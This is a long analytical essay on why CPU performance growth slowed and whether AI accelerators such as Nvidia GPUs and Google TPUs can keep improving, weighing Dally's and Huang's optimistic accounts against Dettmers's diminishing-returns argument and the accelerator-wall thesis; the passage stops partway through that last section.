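Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, 10 of them on sequential work. On four cores it takes 10 + 90/4 = 32.5 seconds, or 3.1 times as fast. On 64 cores it takes 11.4 seconds, or 8.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can bring it below 10 seconds. Even if only 1 percent of the work is sequential, 64 cores run the program about 39 times as fast, while the chip may draw power for all 64.

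How much Amdahl's law limits performance depends on the program. Little of a word processor's work can be split among processors, but matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model, divides into thousands of independent sums. The law therefore constrains a GPU running a language model much less than a CPU running ordinary software.

### Dark silicon

Power limits even a program that divides perfectly among cores. If transistors shrink faster than their power use falls, a chip eventually has more cores than it can run at full speed at once. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

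In an example from 2019, Hennessy considered Intel's largest multicore chip at the time, which had 24 cores and a power limit of 165 watts. One core could run at 3.4 gigahertz, but all 24 at that speed would have drawn 255 watts, so the chip's standard clock was 2.2 gigahertz. He estimated that a 7-nanometre version could hold 64 cores, but that only 46 could be active at once with 180 watts, or 56 with 220 watts.

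Manufacturers have mostly avoided leaving cores dark by running all the cores more slowly and raising the power limit. AMD's top server processor of late 2024 has 192 cores, a base clock of 2.25 gigahertz and a power rating of up to 500 watts. Higher limits help only as long as customers can supply the electricity and remove the heat.

### How far the growth rate fell

The usual figures for the slowdown come from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, and track the fastest processors on the SPEC integer benchmark. The last row below comes from The Shape of Code's blog post *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), which fits a trend to the results for all tested machines.

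| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | fastest processors |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | fastest processors |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | fastest processors |
| From 2015, as of the 2019 edition | 3.5% | 20 years | fastest processors |
| From 2017, as of 2026 | 10.5% | 7 years | all tested systems |

The textbook attributes the 2003 slowdown to power limits and a shortage of instructions that could run in parallel, the 2011 slowdown to Amdahl's law, and the 2015 slowdown to the end of Moore's law. Amdahl's law can affect a supposedly single-processor measure because, since 2007, the companies submitting the fastest results have used compilers that automatically spread a program over several cores.

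Preshing tried to remove the effect of automatic parallelisation by dropping the six test programs that benefited most from it. He found that mainstream processors became 28 times as fast between 1996 and 2004 and 4.6 times as fast over the next eight years, with the later gain equal to 21 percent a year. That is close to the textbook's post-2003 figure of 23 percent, so automatic parallelisation does not explain that figure.

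The 3.5 percent figure looks less solid. It covers only a few years when Intel's progress was unusually slow, and growth was faster afterward. PC Gamer's *Apple announces new M5 chip with double the per core performance* (2025) gives single-core scores on the Geekbench 6 test of about 2,200 for Apple's M1, launched in November 2020, and about 4,100 for the M5 of late 2025. That is an improvement of about 13 percent a year. MacRumors' *M5 Chip Achieves Impressive Feat in 14-Inch MacBook Pro Speed Test* (2025) lists the M5's 4,263 as the highest single-core score among Mac and PC processors in October 2025, with AMD's best at 3,399. One company's chips on one test are not an industry average, but their growth rate is much closer to the broader 10.5 percent than to 3.5.

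If growth had stayed at 52 percent a year, a single core would have become about 10,000 times as fast between 2003 and 2025. The textbook's rates compound to about 12 times, or about 22 times using the higher rate of 10.5 percent for the last ten years. Performance per dollar also grew more slowly. On Thompson's figures, it rose 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, 29 percent from 2004 to 2008, and 8 percent from 2008 to 2013.

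Clock speed seems to explain little of the recent gains in performance. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) analyzes 9,161 SPEC results from 2017 to 2024. It estimates that the full range of clock speeds on sale, from 1.7 to 4.7 gigahertz, changes the score by about 22 percent, while the range of memory bandwidth changes it by a factor of two. Faster memory usually arrives in newer machines with better cores and larger caches, so some of the effect attributed to memory may come from those. SPEC will retire the 2017 suite in November 2026 and replace it, which will make old and new chips harder to compare.

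### What kept growing

Transistor counts kept rising. *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021) reports that the largest chips went from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to 54 billion in 2021, doubling every two years. However, the 2021 record holder is a very large Nvidia GPU. In a 2023 talk, Patterson showed that Intel's processors had about one-fifteenth as many transistors as Moore's prediction implied. He added that transistor counts no longer double at a fixed cost or power.

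Core counts grew from one to more than a hundred. In 2018 Karl Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* found that additional transistors were going into extra cores, and that gains on the single-thread benchmark came mainly from compilers. AMD and Intel later began assembling server processors from several smaller pieces of silicon, called chiplets, which made room for more cores but didn't make each core faster.

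Total throughput, the work a whole chip completes per second, grew more slowly than the number of cores. SPEC (2025) lists two results for the same model of Cisco server on a floating-point throughput test. With two AMD chips totalling 96 cores at 3.65 gigahertz, the server scored 1,580. With two totalling 288 cores at 2.2 gigahertz, it scored 2,120, which is 34 percent more work from three times as many cores. The slower clock explains much of the shortfall, but cores multiplied by clock speed still rose 81 percent. The rest of the shortfall probably reflects cores competing for the same memory.

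### Forecasts that failed

For years the chip industry published a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. According to Gropp's lecture slides, *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, the 2006 edition predicted that clock speeds would reach 20 gigahertz by 2012. Actual processors stayed between 3 and 4 gigahertz. The forecasters cut their forecast of annual clock speed growth from almost 18 percent to about 8 percent starting in 2007, and to 4.3 percent in 2012. The 2006 edition was right about how fast transistors could switch, but it did not account for the heat from billions of them switching at that speed.

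Other people then treated the forecasts as measurements. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes a chart of clock speeds over four decades. According to the chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the values for 2001 to 2016 came from the 2002 roadmap. More than a quarter of the curve covered years after the book's publication, and that part turned out to be wrong.

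Predictions that progress was about to end have a poor record too. In 2009 the press reported Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, as saying that silicon was in its last decade as the base material of processors, but processors still use it. A 2016 headline in *IEEE Spectrum* about the roadmap's final edition read "Transistors will stop shrinking in 2021", yet Apple's M5 uses a 3-nanometre process that is denser than anything available in 2021. Process names like "3-nanometre" no longer describe the size of any physical feature, so the headline was closer to the truth about individual dimensions than about how many transistors fit on a chip.

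Much of the disagreement over whether Moore's law has ended arises because people use the term to mean different things. Transistor counts on the largest chips have kept rising, while the fall in cost per transistor, Moore's original subject, has slowed more sharply.

Bill Dally, the Nvidia scientist who now expects AI chips to keep improving, once predicted that single-threaded performance would grow 19 percent a year. According to Preshing, Dally later said the true figure was closer to 5 percent. Preshing's own measurement was 21 percent, which suggests that Dally's original forecast was more accurate.

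### Two readings of the slowdown

One reading is that sources of gain always run out and engineers find new ones. When they could no longer get more performance from a single stream of instructions, they turned to multiple cores, and when those brought diminishing returns, to chips specialised for narrow kinds of work. Hennessy calculates that throughput grew about 1.4-fold a year for more than 40 years, through several such changes, or roughly a millionfold in total. But that average includes the fast decades, so it doesn't show how much growth slowed after them.

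The other explanation is that the rapid gains depended on one regularity, Dennard scaling, and that nothing has replaced it. Each time transistors shrank, every kind of program ran faster without using more power. Multiple cores help only programs whose work can be split among them, while larger caches and better prediction give small gains and use more energy. Better switches replaced earlier kinds, but none has replaced the silicon transistor in processors since its voltage stopped falling.

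For a single core, the evidence favours the second reading, since performance growth fell from 52 percent a year to 23 and then to about 10, despite two decades of effort and a huge market for faster processors. Throughput growth held up much better on work that divides easily among processors, as the computation for language models does. But AI chips use the same transistors as CPUs and have improved without Dennard scaling for most of their history, so their designers have had to find other ways to do more arithmetic with each joule.

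## The view that engineering gains will keep compounding in AI chips

In a 2018 keynote, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times as fast in five years, whereas Moore's law would have made them only ten times as fast. He called this a new, "supercharged" law. *IEEE Spectrum* named it Huang's law, according to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about computer chips. The name now refers to the claim that GPU performance on AI work grows faster than Moore's law.

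Huang compared his chips with a generous version of Moore's law. Tenfold in five years means a doubling every 18 months, whereas a doubling every two years gives less than a sixfold gain over the same period. His 25-fold gain was for simulating molecules, not for AI. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, using figures from Bill Dally, that Nvidia's chips had become 317 times as fast on one class of AI calculation in seven and a half years, which is more than a doubling every year. The fastest microprocessors improved 52 percent a year in their best period.

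### Where a thousandfold gain came from

In 2023, Dally put the improvement in a single GPU running neural networks at 1,000-fold over ten years. Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, lists the four factors Dally multiplied to reach that figure. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a talk at the National University of Singapore, extended this account to a 5,000-fold improvement over 12 years.

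| Source of gain | 2023 account | 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× (implied) |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | 2× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Dies per package | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 5,000× |

Dally gave no separate figure for complex instructions in 2026, but 5,000 divided by the other four factors leaves 13.

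### Fewer bits per number

A multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication on paper. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36. The circuit does the same with binary digits, so its size grows with the square of the number of digits.

A floating-point number stores its digits in a fraction and its scale in an exponent. An FP32 fraction has 24 binary digits, counting a leading 1 that the chip does not store, so multiplying two of them takes 24 × 24 = 576 single-digit products. An FP16 fraction has 11 digits, so the same step takes 121 products, about 4.8 times fewer.

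Lower-precision arithmetic lets designers fit several times as many multipliers into the same silicon area and power budget. Dally's lecture slides, *Deep Learning Hardware* (2022), give figures for a 45-nanometre process. A 16-bit floating-point (FP16) multiplier takes up 1,640 square micrometres and uses 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per multiplication. A 32-bit (FP32) multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and uses 3.7 picojoules, which is 4.7 times the area and 3.4 times the energy.

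Other parts of the chip shrink less. The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its bits, and chips usually add up the products at higher precision so that rounding errors don't accumulate. On Nvidia's A100 GPU of 2020, peak speed without sparsity was 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 624 at 8 and 1,248 at 4, so each halving of the bits only doubled the speed. Dally credits the move from 32 bits to 4 with a 32-fold gain, which is between the eightfold gain from three such doublings and the 64-fold gain from a purely quadratic rule. His breakdown is a designer's estimate of how to divide the credit, and its basis is less firm than that of the breakdown Danowitz and colleagues made for microprocessors.

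Using fewer bits helps only if the model still gives good answers. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and Nvidia's engineers found two ways to place those values better.

The first method is to ignore rare extreme values. If a model's weights range from −0.8 to 0.8 but nearly all lie between −0.2 and 0.2, sixteen evenly spaced values are 0.107 apart over the full range and 0.027 apart over the narrow one. The narrower spacing is four times as fine, which is equal to two extra bits of precision. The few weights outside the narrow range are rounded to its nearest edge. Narrowing the range increases this clipping error but reduces the error from spacing, and the best range balances the two. Dally reports that four bits with this method are almost as accurate as six without it.

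The second is to give small groups of numbers their own scale. Earlier chips used one scale factor for a whole layer of the model, which wasted precision wherever some weights were much larger than others. NVFP4, the 4-bit format in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, stores an 8-bit scale factor with every 16 numbers. The scale factors bring the total to 4.5 bits per number, but Dally estimates that they add about one bit of precision.

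Dally also disputes that each number needs at least one bit. Arithmetic coding can store a stream of symbols in less than one bit each on average if some symbols are much more common than others. But this mostly saves memory and data movement, because the processor still has to decode the numbers before multiplying them. Dally notes in his slides that coding makes the arithmetic less efficient.

### One instruction for many operations

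Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it, and collect the numbers to work on. In a GPU, almost all the energy goes into these steps. They use about 30 picojoules, adjusted to a 45-nanometre process, while one FP16 multiplication with its addition uses only 1.5.

Nvidia's answer was to make each instruction do more. Its tensor cores, introduced in 2017, multiply two four-by-four matrices with a single instruction. The same job takes 64 instructions if each does one multiplication and one addition:

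- 64 separate instructions use 64 × (30 + 1.5) = 2,016 picojoules.
- One matrix instruction uses 30 + 110 = 140 picojoules.

The saving is about 14 times, close to the 12.5 that Dally credits to complex instructions.

This reverses the lesson of RISC, whose designers dropped complex instructions that programs rarely used. But neural networks use matrix instructions constantly, and The Chip Letter quotes Dally as saying that for this work "you don't want RISC".

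The 2017 chip also shows how much design can achieve without smaller transistors. The table combines Dally's slides with his 2026 talk, and its last row is the 2012 speed multiplied by his figure of 5,000.

| GPU | Year | Process node | Peak speed (trillion operations/s) | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 3.9 | FP32 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 21 | FP16 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 nm | 125 | FP16 |
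| Q8000 | 2018 | 16 nm | 261 | 8-bit integer |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1,248 | 8-bit integer, sparse |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 4 nm | about 20,000 | 4-bit, sparse |

Between 2016 and 2018, peak performance rose twelvefold on what Dally counts as a single process node. Ordinary FP32 throughput rose only from 10.6 to 15 trillion operations a second between the P100 and the V100, so programs that couldn't use matrix instructions gained much less.

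Complex instructions also made low precision save much more energy. Suppose a new format cuts the energy used for arithmetic to a quarter. With 64 separate instructions, the total falls from 2,016 picojoules to 1,944, a saving of under 4 percent. With one matrix instruction, it falls from 140 to 57.5, so the chip can do 2.4 times as much work for the same energy. The two improvements depend on each other, so engineers had to pursue both. Dally puts the overhead in today's GPUs at about 11 percent, so removing it would save at most about a tenth of the energy.

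### Skipping zeros

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero and barely affect the answer. In 2015 Dally and Song Han, then a researcher at Stanford, showed that developers could remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. In principle, a chip could then skip every multiplication by zero.

Skipping multiplications by zero was hard in practice because the remaining weights sit in irregular positions, and working out which numbers belong together can use more energy than the skipped multiplications save. Dally lists several of his own failed designs, including a research chip called SCNN that multiplied all the nonzero numbers first and sorted the results afterwards.

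Structured sparsity, which Nvidia adopted in 2020, allows at most two nonzero weights in every group of four. If a group is 0.9, 0.02, −0.6 and 0.01, the developer sets the two small weights to zero and trains the network a little more so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores 0.9 and −0.6 with their positions, picks out the two matching inputs, and does two multiplications instead of four.

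Dally counts sparsity as a doubling of speed for every Nvidia GPU since 2020, but only models that developers have pruned in the required pattern get the benefit. The A100's usual speed at 8 bits is therefore 624 trillion operations a second, and the gain since 2012 without sparsity is 158 times instead of 317.

### What smaller transistors and extra silicon added

Dally finds that manufacturing improvements between the 28-nanometre and 4-nanometre process nodes increased speed per watt only threefold. The node names suggest a sevenfold improvement, but he points out that the spacing of the chip's metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold.

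In Dally's account, manufacturing has contributed much less to GPUs than it did to microprocessors. He credits it with 1.6 of the GPU's 12.3 doublings in performance. By Danowitz and colleagues' figures, faster transistors supplied about five of the microprocessor's 11.5 doublings between the 80386 and 2012. If Dally is right, the slowing of Moore's law should hurt AI chips much less than it hurt CPUs.

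The technology writer Joel Hruska objected in 2020 that Huang's law can't exist independently of Moore's law, and he seems partly right. Smaller multipliers and larger instructions help when the chip has room for many more arithmetic units, and smaller transistors provided much of that room. Dally's measure, speed per watt, leaves this out, just as measuring by gate speed did for microprocessors. Manufacturing probably contributed more than the threefold gain he credits to it.

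The last factor is two dies per package. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can cover only a limited area at a time, about the size of the largest GPU dies, so Nvidia joined two full-size dies with very fast, short links and sold the pair as one Blackwell GPU. Dally admits that the company "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting this as a doubling, and says the gain per die is 2,500-fold.

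The 2026 figure is about five times the 2023 figure. As the table shows, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled it, adding a second die doubled it again, and manufacturing raised it 1.2 times (3 ÷ 2.5), for a combined gain of 4.8 times. The pace of improvement continued, but nearly all of the latest gain came from narrower numbers and more silicon.

### Google's record from 2017 to 2025

Google's TPUs, which have a different design, are a second case. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares the five generations that Google built for training. Google connects these chips in groups called pods, each of which works as one supercomputer.

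| Generation | Year | Chip peak, BF16 (TFLOP/s) | Chip peak, FP8 (TFLOP/s) | Chips per pod | Pod speed (v2 = 1) | Pod speed per watt (v2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | – | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | – | 1,024 | 10 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | – | 4,096 | 100 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 459 | 8,960 | 350 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 9,216 | 3,600 | 29.3 |

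Pods became 3,600 times as fast in eight years because they used 36 times as many chips and each chip was about 100 times as fast. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 2 of the gain per chip, which leaves a factor of about 50. Ironwood also has two compute dies in each package, so the gain per die at a constant number format is about 25 times.

Jouppi and colleagues describe the pod's growth as nearly 100 percent a year, but this is an arithmetic error. Doubling every year for eight years would give a 256-fold increase, and a 3,600-fold increase requires growth of about 178 percent a year. Most buyers care more about speed per watt, which rose 53 percent a year, almost the same as the 52 percent that single processors achieved from 1986 to 2003. Without the change of number format, the rise was 40 percent a year.

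This is in some ways better evidence for continued compounding than Dally's breakdown. Google's 2017 chip already had the two largest improvements in his list. It calculated in BF16, a 16-bit format with an even shorter fraction than FP16, and its multipliers formed large grids that did tens of thousands of operations per clock tick, so instruction overhead was already small. The later chips kept the same basic design, and their engineers mostly added more and larger units. Yet speed per watt at a constant format rose by a factor of nearly 15. Jouppi and colleagues credit denser circuits, liquid cooling, and better power delivery and packaging, but they don't say how much each contributed. If manufacturing contributed a factor of 3, about what Dally estimates for GPUs, the other changes would account for a factor of about 5.

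Supporters of this view also use the TPUs' record to answer a 2019 paper by Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff, which argued that specialised chips hit an "accelerator wall". According to the paper, designers get large gains in the first couple of generations by fitting a chip to its task, and after that most of the improvement comes from Moore's law. The TPUs are past their second generation, but without a breakdown by cause, their record doesn't show how much of the later gain came from manufacturing.

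The growth was also uneven. Speed per watt barely moved between TPU v4 and v5p, from 4.9 to 5.2 times the 2017 level, and then rose 5.6-fold with Ironwood. Anyone who had fitted a trend in 2023 would have expected much less. These figures are peak speeds divided by rated power. When Google instead calculated the carbon emissions from running its chips per operation actually used, Ironwood was about 3.7 times better than v5p. Memory bandwidth per chip rose only about tenfold while peak speed rose a hundredfold, so it is unclear how much of the added speed a language model can use.

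### Lessons from microprocessor history

In the Google paper, David Patterson, who helped invent RISC, and his three co-writers compare today's chips with those from two earlier periods when processor design settled down. IBM's System/360 made cache memory and backward-compatible instruction sets standard in the 1960s, and Intel's Pentium Pro did the same for out-of-order execution in the 1990s. They suggest that six features of the TPU, including grids of multipliers, short number formats and HBM, may define training chips in the 2020s, and they hope the TPU will last for decades as those designs did.

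The comparison is about longevity more than speed, but the microprocessor's stable design also helped performance. Once most chips ran the same instructions, engineers could improve them part by part for decades while customers kept their software. Google similarly says that software written for one generation of TPUs carries over to the next.

Jim Keller worked on processors at AMD, Apple, Tesla and Intel, as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jim Keller* recounts, and now runs Tenstorrent, which sells AI chips in competition with Nvidia. In that interview, he said engineers ordinarily improve a processor by enlarging a buffer or cache, or by adding another arithmetic unit. According to TechPowerUp's *Jim Keller on Moore's Law, Microprocessors, and Designing Chips from Scratch*, he said such changes easily yield 10 percent at a time. Seven successive gains of that size nearly double a chip's speed (1.1⁷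 = 1.95).

Keller similarly believes that Moore's law rests on thousands of innovations in materials, physics, chemistry and other fields, according to Summify's digest of his remarks. He says people wrongly declare it dead because they look only at the shrinking of transistors. More recently, he told EE Times that AI chips need no new principles ("There are no new laws") because AI computation has its roots in the high-performance computing of the 1970s (Ward-Foxton, 2026, *Jim Keller*).

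Keller applies the limits in the old laws as well as the methods. He cites Amdahl's law to explain why AI programs that carry out long tasks now need more CPU time. Because AI chips have become fast, these programs spend more of their time on the steps that only a CPU can do. He also cites Rent's rule, from IBM in the 1960s, which implies that a chip's computing area grows faster than the edge available for outside connections. He thinks success comes from balancing computation, memory and communication, so his view supports steady improvement in whole systems more than a rapid rise in arithmetic speed alone.

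Supercomputers provide another precedent. In 2008 Dave Turek of IBM said that an exascale computer, one that does a billion billion operations a second, could need 2 gigawatts if it used only CPU cores. Today's exascale machines use about 20 megawatts, a hundredth as much. In *Ode to relentless engineering*, Duraisamy (2026) credits better chips, memory, connections, cooling and software. He takes this lesson from a talk by Thomas Zacharia, a senior executive at the chip company AMD, who said that people who work on AI shouldn't forget it.

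The example shows how badly a straight extrapolation can fail when engineers are free to redesign the system. It is less reassuring about AI chips than it looks, because Turek's estimate assumed only CPU cores, while modern exascale machines do most of their arithmetic on GPUs. AI made that switch more than a decade ago and can't make it again. Duraisamy also admits some sampling bias in his examples, which include batteries and solar panels, since other promising technologies never became cheap.

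### The argument from many sources of improvement

The general argument from these accounts is that a chip's speed on a real task depends on several things engineers can improve separately, such as the energy each operation uses, the overhead around that operation, the number of operations a model can skip, the amount of silicon in a package, and the links between chips. Gains in one multiply gains in the others. When gains from one source slow, engineers put more effort into the rest, and some find new sources, so progress doesn't depend on any single source lasting.

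A reader commenting on The Chip Letter draws a parallel with disk drives, whose capacity grew even faster than processors improved for much of the Dennard scaling era. Drive makers could improve the magnetic material, the heads that read it, the data encoding, the track spacing and the number of platters. Different suppliers worked on each part, so no single supplier had to sustain the whole trend.

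In AI, engineering gains also come from outside the chip. Dally says that software tuning alone raised the performance of Nvidia's H100 GPU on a standard test by 2.5 to 3 times in six months. Dylan Patel argues that the largest gains come from designing models, software and chips together. He cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that designed its mixture-of-experts models to suit one generation of Nvidia GPUs (Sequoia Capital). Dan Fu says that most AI systems run current chips far below their peak performance (Together AI's *Research POV* (2025)).

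The LessWrong essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* treats past trends as a baseline for the future. It argues that because people have often said Moore's law was about to end, new warnings should be treated with caution unless the reasons for them are much better than before. This rule is sensible for transistor counts, where the warnings mostly came too early, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to clock speed or single-core performance in the early 2000s. How much weight it deserves for AI chips depends on which of these trends they resemble.

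Dally said in 2023 that engineers a generation ago could rely on the physics of smaller and faster transistors, while today each new processor needs fresh inventions. His list for AI chips contains no repeatable step that improves chips as much as shrinking transistors once did. The pace therefore depends on new ideas, and Dally is confident that his team has them.

The Chip Letter settles on what it calls a weak form of Huang's law, in which AI hardware will improve faster than Moore's law, but by a shrinking margin as engineers use up the easier gains. In 2020, Hruska suggested waiting ten years to see whether the trend still held.

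### Ideas in the pipeline

Dally's 2022 slides make it possible to compare his expectations with what happened next. In their conclusion he asks "How do we keep doubling?" and lists four sources of future gains:

- **Logarithmic numbers.** The chip stores the logarithm of each number, so that multiplying two numbers becomes adding their logarithms. At 8 bits an addition uses about a seventh of the energy of a multiplication. Rounding is also more even, with a worst-case error of 9 percent at 4 bits, against 13 percent for a comparable floating-point format and 33 percent for integers. The drawback is that adding two numbers in this form is hard, although a chip can group the products and convert them only once, after thousands of additions.
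- **More sparsity.** Chips could skip zeros in the data as well as in the weights, and could work with only 25 or 10 percent of the weights instead of 50.
- **Better circuits.** A research design for on-chip wiring used a quarter of the usual energy to move data.
- **Manufacturing.** Dally expected a further factor of 2 to 2.5 compared with 16 nanometres.

Four years later, logarithmic numbers have had little commercial success. Dally says this is because floating-point formats are almost as good and more familiar. Nvidia's chips still use sparsity to skip two weights in every four. The next doublings came from 4-bit numbers, which relied on the per-group scaling that the slides had also described, and from a second die, which was not on the list. The forecast missed some of the sources of improvement, but the doubling continued, as supporters' argument predicts.

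Nvidia tests many of these ideas in small research chips before it puts them into GPUs. One such chip, MAGNet, reached about 100 trillion operations per second per watt on 4-bit numbers, half of them zero. The A100 reaches about 6 trillion with sparsity. This comparison overstates the prototype's advantage, because a GPU also needs power for its main memory, its links to other chips and the circuits that make it programmable. Dally himself says the matrix arithmetic is the easy part of a chip and everything around it is hard.

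### What the makers promise

Nvidia has announced Vera Rubin as the successor to Blackwell, to be followed by a design called Feynman (*NVIDIA at GTC 2025* (2025)). Huang presented Rubin as the next platform in March 2026 (NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026)), and HotHardware reported in August that the company had begun shipping it. In its summary of the March event, Nvidia described the improvement of whole systems, from power supply to applications, by saying that "each layer compounds the next" (*2026 Highlights* (2026)).

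Huang's forecasts have grown. In January 2026 he told the podcast No Priors that AI hardware improves "five to 10x every single year", and put the gain over ten years at 100,000 to a million times (quoted in rob137, 2026, *rule of 72*). The two figures don't agree, because fivefold annual gains would compound to nearly ten million times in a decade, while a million times requires only about fourfold a year. Both forecasts are far above the gains Dally describes for a single GPU, where performance roughly doubled each year.

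The units may explain part of the difference. At the March event Huang compared systems by the number of tokens they produce per gigawatt of electricity, and treated tokens as revenue. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, points out that this comparison leaves out the cost of building the datacenter, which he puts at about $10 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell at 2026 prices, and more for Rubin. A system can therefore improve much more in tokens per watt than in tokens per dollar.

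A Blackwell system can give a single user about 250 tokens a second, and Dally wants later GPUs to reach 2,500 or 5,000. More arithmetic capacity won't achieve this, because at that speed the chip spends its time reading weights from memory and exchanging results with other chips. He also says future GPUs can use well under four bits per number, but declines to give details of unreleased products.

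In a 2026 talk, Dally showed ten-million-fold growth in the computing used to train the largest models, and an audience member doubted that the next ten years could match it. Dally replied that the single GPU had contributed only a factor of 5,000, and the rest came from using thousands of GPUs at once. He agreed that some of the easy gains "have been mined" and that the step after 4-bit numbers would be harder, but he saw room for several more doublings. He said "we'll still get there" if each generation keeps doubling performance.

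A forecast that performance will double with each generation is more modest than it sounds, because the seven steps from the K20X's generation to Blackwell averaged about 3.4 times each. Recent generations have come about two years apart, so doubling with each would give a 32-fold gain in ten years, or 41 percent a year. That is the pace of Moore's law, and the ten-year gain would be about a thirtieth of the one Dally reported for the decade to 2023.

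## The view that AI chips have used up gains that happen only once

Tim Dettmers thinks the doublings Bill Dally is counting on won't come, although Dettmers's own research contributed to one of the latest. He worked for years on quantization, which stores a neural network's numbers in fewer bits, and he says Nvidia used findings from one of his papers in its Blackwell GPUs. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) recalls that by August 2024 he saw quantization and other efficiency research reaching diminishing returns, and he switched to working on programs that write and repair software.

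### Dettmers's argument

His December 2025 essay starts from the general rule that "linear progress needs exponential resources". If each equal improvement takes twice the effort of the one before, the effort soon becomes too great to sustain. He says the rule holds because physical resources interfere with each other as they accumulate in one place, and because ideas overlap. He grants that two independent ideas can together have a far larger effect than either alone, but argues that in a mature field almost every new idea refines an old one and adds little.

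Dettmers agrees with Dally that independent gains multiply, but doubts that enough of them are left. His rule is imprecise as a general law, since single processors improved 52 percent a year for 17 years, which is exponential progress no matter how fast the effort behind it grew. He also draws on physics, where experiments cost billions and answer fewer and fewer questions. That comparison is weak because physicists are looking for unknown laws, while a chip designer only needs a better device.

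GPUs avoided diminishing returns for a while, he argues, because designers kept adding features unrelated to earlier ones. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, HBM, a circuit that works out where data sits in memory, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. In his view, each helped but left little room for further gains. He says GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and "after that, we added one-off features that exhaust quickly."

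An example in his 2023 guide to buying GPUs shows how a feature runs out. Dettmers counts the clock ticks that part of a GPU needs to multiply two 32-by-32 matrices:

- Without tensor cores, the chip spends 200 ticks fetching the numbers from main memory, 8 × 34 = 272 ticks on fetches from nearby memory, and 8 × 4 = 32 ticks on arithmetic, for a total of 504.
- With tensor cores, it spends 200 ticks on main memory, 34 on nearby memory and 1 on arithmetic, for a total of 235.

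Tensor cores make the job 2.1 times as fast. If a later chip did the arithmetic instantly, the total would fall only from 235 ticks to 234. Dettmers calls the example simplified, and newer GPUs can fetch data while they calculate, but the example explains why he expects little from faster arithmetic.

His dates don't quite fit his argument. Nvidia's GPUs had 16-bit arithmetic by 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, and Google's 2017 TPU used HBM. So half of the six features arrived before the 2018 peak he identifies in performance per cost, and they contributed to it. This weakens his claim of a break in 2018 more than his claim that the features run out.

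Dettmers expects better HBM and packaging to help somewhat. He also sees room to improve whole racks of GPUs, for example in moving key-value caches between chips, but thinks this room will run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers concludes from this that AI models have "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" left, because he believes GPU progress no longer cancels out the rising demand for computing, as it once did. Suppose each step up in a model's quality takes ten times as much computing as the last. If chips do ten times as much work per dollar by the next step, a training run that cost $100 million still costs $100 million. If chips don't improve, the next three steps cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. The period he gives ends between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

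### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered with his own essay and then debated Dettmers in January 2026. According to Together AI, where he works, Fu points out that recent large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that inference often uses less than 10 percent. He also expects a gain from training models in 4-bit numbers, and he thinks that today's models are weak evidence of what the newest chips can do because developers trained them on older ones.

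The gains Fu identifies are large, but they can happen only once. Utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, so raising it from 20 percent can speed up training by at most five times. If 4-bit training doubled the speed again and the two gains multiplied fully, the total would be tenfold. Progress at the past rate, which Dally reports as roughly one doubling a year, would use up a tenfold gain in a little over three years. Fu's figures are a good reason to doubt that progress will stop in 2027, but much weaker evidence that it will continue for decades.

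Dettmers and Fu also mean different things when they call a gain used up. Dettmers considers the gain from 4-bit numbers used up because chips that support them are on sale. Fu counts the gain only when developers train and run their models with 4-bit numbers, which can happen years later.

### The accelerator wall

A more exact version of Dettmers's argument is almost seven years older than his essay. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, set out to measure how much of a specialised chip's improvement comes from its designers and how much from better transistors. Computer architects need to separate the two for the same reason that a spectator at a race would want to know who is riding a bicycle and who is driving a Lamborghini, as an article on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, puts it. Fuchs and Wentzlaff split the improvement from one chip to another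 into two factors:

total gain = gain from transistors × gain from design.

They call the second factor the chip specialization return. For example, chips built only to mine bitcoin became 510 times as fast per square millimetre over the period plotted. Better transistors alone would have made them 307 times as fast, so design contributed a factor of 510 / 307, or about 1.7.

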